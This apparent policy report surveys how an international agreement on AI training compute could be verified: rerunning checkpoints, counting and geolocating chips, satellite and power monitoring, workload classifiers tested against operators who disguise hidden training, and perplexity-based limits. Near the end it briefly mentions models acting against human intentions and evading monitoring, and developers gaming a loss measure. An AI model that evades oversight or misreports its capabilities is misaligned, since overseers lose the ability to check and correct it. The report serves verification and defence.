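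One check in the proposal needs no machine learning. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the declared calculations on a trusted computer and compares the results with the saved copies. If the operator's declarations were false for 1 per cent of the intervals, and rerunning always exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The two governments would first have to build a computer that both trust with the developer's secrets. They would also have to allow for small differences in the results, because the same calculation can vary from one run to the next. This check covers only the work the operator has declared, so the verifier still needs sensors or chip logs to establish that the chips did nothing else.

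Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods in their catalogue would need years of development. The methods are meant to locate AI chips, verify that known chips are not taking part in a large training run, and confirm that a state has presented the right model for testing. One of the more promising is a secure processor beside each AI chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. The processor could sit in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Until such devices exist, governments can often give inspectors access instead, for example by letting them visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

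### Where machine learning would do the judging

Many of these checks produce too much data for people to review. Machine learning could do some of the sorting, but an operator who deceived it would benefit in the same way as a state that deceives a satellite-image classifier.

| Task | Who controls the data | What could contradict a false reading | Tests against a deceptive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
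| Finding data centres in satellite and thermal images | The satellite company controls the image, the owner controls the site | Electricity supply, chip sales, staff, a visit | None known |
| Finding anomalies in chip records | Manufacturers, sellers and owners | Physical counts, factory records | None known |
| Classifying work from the chip's own readings | The operator, unless the chip is secure | An external power sensor, rerunning declared work | 20 kinds of disguise on nine types of GPU |
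| Classifying work from an external power sensor | The verifier, if it has access to the site | Rerunning declared work, network data | Four or five kinds of disguise on a single GPU |
| Classifying work from network data | The verifier, if both sides trust the tap | Power readings, rerunning declared work | None known |

### The search for hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a register of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips outside the system. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They think governments could solve the other two problems with present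 technology, but they leave aside law, commerce and national sovereignty, which could well be the bigger obstacles.

By their account, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. At the speed assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would need most of a year for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A faster site would need more chips, so satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding it. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell tenfold, 1,000 chips could do the work in the same time, using about one megawatt.

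The research group Epoch AI has tried to find the largest data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The search covered only large sites and used only public information, so governments should be able to find more. Epoch AI did better at identifying owners, tracing 15.7 million chips to companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and could not assign the rest to a major owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

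A classifier could sort satellite images for buildings with large cooling systems, and thermal images could show which of them give off a lot of heat, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. But neither image shows whether the chips inside are training an AI model or running a bank's accounts. The 10-megawatt figure also describes what satellites can find when nobody is trying to hide the site. None of the experiments on misleading image-recognition models tested a search for data centres, so nobody has measured how far the detection rate falls when an owner tries to avoid detection.

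Electricity use is a useful second source of evidence because a large site needs a power supply that satellite images may not show. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that energy monitoring could find large groups of GPUs and roughly estimate how many operations they perform. However, a government that runs the grid may also control the records of electricity use.

### Counting and locating chips

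Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored site. If every new chip were tracked this way, states would need to search only for those made before the agreement.

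Inspectors can check a declared stock of chips with the IAEA's sampling formula. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. Checking 230 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, inspectors have to check about 2,280 for the same chance. These figures hold only if inspectors can tell a genuine chip from a dummy and nobody can move chips between sites during the count.

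Worldwide totals are much less precise. A 1 per cent error in a count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for 20 sites of the size that satellites can reliably find. Better factory records would reduce the error for new chips but not for those already sold.

Chips could also report their own location. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip's distance from a server can be no more than

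distance = 200,000 × t/2

where t is the time in seconds between the message and the reply. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow network can make the chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the reply really comes from that chip. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. Inspections need no new chips and could start at once, if governments agreed to them.

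Machine learning could compare records of chip production, sale, repair and disposal and flag chips whose records do not match. A new chip register would probably contain many innocent errors in its first years, as chemical declarations still do, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating. The best independent check is a physical count, which shows whether the chips are present but not how they have been used.

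### Recognising what a chip is doing

A verifier can check what a chip is doing by looking for the physical traces of training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have since published three such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. These show how hard a chip is working without revealing the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to distinguish training from other work. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, detecting 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1 per cent of other work.

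They then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and improving the classifier. For each of the 20 kinds of disguise, they tested a version of the classifier trained on all the others. It was right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but only 43 per cent of the time on the hardest disguise. Classifying a chip's work as harmless lowers the odds of hidden training by a factor of about 88 if the operator uses no disguise (0.969/0.011), but by a factor of only 1.7 if the operator uses the hardest one (0.969/0.57).

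The result also assumes that the readings are genuine. They pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari require chips with built-in protection against tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping the verifier's own probe around a GPU's power cable. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, inference and other computing, with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data.

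Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four kinds of disguise, again testing each on a classifier that had not learned from it. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by three of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent. An extra rule raised the lowest figure to 98 per cent, but the researchers designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the improvement is only weak evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet.

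Disguising the work slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training, so a hidden run would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A state would then need more chips or more time, which would give compute accounting a better chance of exposing the difference.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method in which the verifier first records the operator's permitted work on the operator's own chip, and a model then flags anything that looks different. The model needs no examples of training or of disguises. In tests on one GPU, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

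One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips raise them at the same time, since a large training run uses many chips at once. That should remove most false alarms if they occur independently, but a software update could set off thousands of chips simultaneously. Kimpson's test used only one chip and a small AI model, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

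The main weakness is the initial recording. If it omits a permitted kind of work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, but inspectors will at least know that something is wrong. If training takes place during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising alarms during permitted work. Inspectors can run some known training to see whether the monitor flags it, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure. They would therefore need to control what the chip does while they record it. Baker and colleagues have suggested making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. This would prevent such interference, but the recordings would have to match the operator's chips closely enough.

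Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not consider their four disguises a comprehensive test. Only Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly let the attacker respond to the classifier, and their hardest case had the lowest detection rate of the three studies. They also had less detailed data, so the lower rate may be partly due to the sensor. A fair comparison would test an external probe over several rounds against people who know how it works.

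Network data could provide another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips. A verifier could then compare the fingerprints with the declared work. The method provides raw evidence of what known chips did, but the paper does not address how to find undeclared chips.

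Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. Chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering questions in text requires very little outside traffic. Suppose each update of a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers requires exchanging 200 gigabytes, and inspectors limit traffic in and out of a group of 128 chips to one megabyte a second. One exchange would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of updates. At the same speed, the group could still send its users about 250,000 short words a second. The limit doesn't rely on a classifier to judge what the chips are doing, so an operator has no model to deceive. However, inspectors must make sure the limit stays in place, and training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

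### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear record shows that rival states can accept intrusive checks. Baker concluded in 2023 that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying rules on AI training with large numbers of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear verification had overcome. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed where they based nuclear weapons, so governments might also agree to disclose their data centres. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

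This conclusion depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited verification system early, with powers they could extend later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker also expected states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, although this could change as the risks grow.

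Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also take nuclear arms control as their model but doubt that its present methods would work for AI. Private companies lead AI development, while governments led nuclear weapons development. AI also advances so fast that it could change during negotiations. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, such as the neutron measurements that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

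Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. They blame the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the fact that most of the technology also has peaceful uses. Military AI may be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and civilian uses are difficult to separate from military ones. Yet they call computing power a "quantifiable and verifiable metric" and suggest monitoring how much armed forces use for AI. They assume that computing power is a better guide to risk in military systems than in general ones, and they want researchers to test this hypothesis.

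The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because Baker's optimism is about large collections of special chips, while the doubts of Fujimoto and Benz are mostly about software. Like plutonium, advanced chips come from a small number of plants, and inspectors can count them. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors found uranium particles years after Iran had used the material, but a calculation leaves no such residue. If the operator has deleted its records and the verifier had no sensor in place during the calculation, inspectors may find no evidence of it.

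A reactor needs weeks or months to produce useful amounts of plutonium, whereas software can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work in seconds. An inspection every few months can confirm that the chips are still there, but only continuous monitoring can confirm what they did between visits. Workload classification therefore matters much more to a compute agreement than camera review does to nuclear safeguards, where inspectors can still measure the material later.

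Nuclear verification has also been weakest at finding undeclared sites, the problem that most worries Koopmanschap and Barten. According to Baker, in 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of 132 states were free of undeclared nuclear activity, even with the stronger powers of the Additional Protocol. Under a compute agreement with similar delays, verifiers could find a hidden training run long after the developer had started using the model.

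### Limits measured by perplexity

Chip counts and training operations are indirect measures of what worries governments, which is what the models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Over n such pieces,

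loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose a first limit,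 a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it accounts for more efficient pretraining. Developers are getting more out of each operation, so a fixed limit on operations allows steadily better models. A member of the evaluation organisation METR made this argument in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mowshowitz objects that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare because developers use different data and divide text into pieces differently. OpenAI's own figures show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models had improved greatly.

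Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

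Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, because they could make a model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

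Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but others have raised some of the same objections. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four objections that Pachocki had acknowledged: scores are hard to compare between companies, they are far removed from tests that could guide decisions, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game the measure, though less easily than they could game a promise to write a convincing safety argument. They support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules, but prefer other proposals for slowing AI development.

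A perplexity score that a company calculates from its own model is, in arms control terms, a declaration, and it is no better protected against false reporting than a weight on a customs form. Developers usually want their models to look strong, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look weak. Inspectors can count chips without access to the software. To check a score, however, they would have to test the model and confirm that it was the one the company had trained and was using. Secure areas inside some chips could allow such a test without exposing the model, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.
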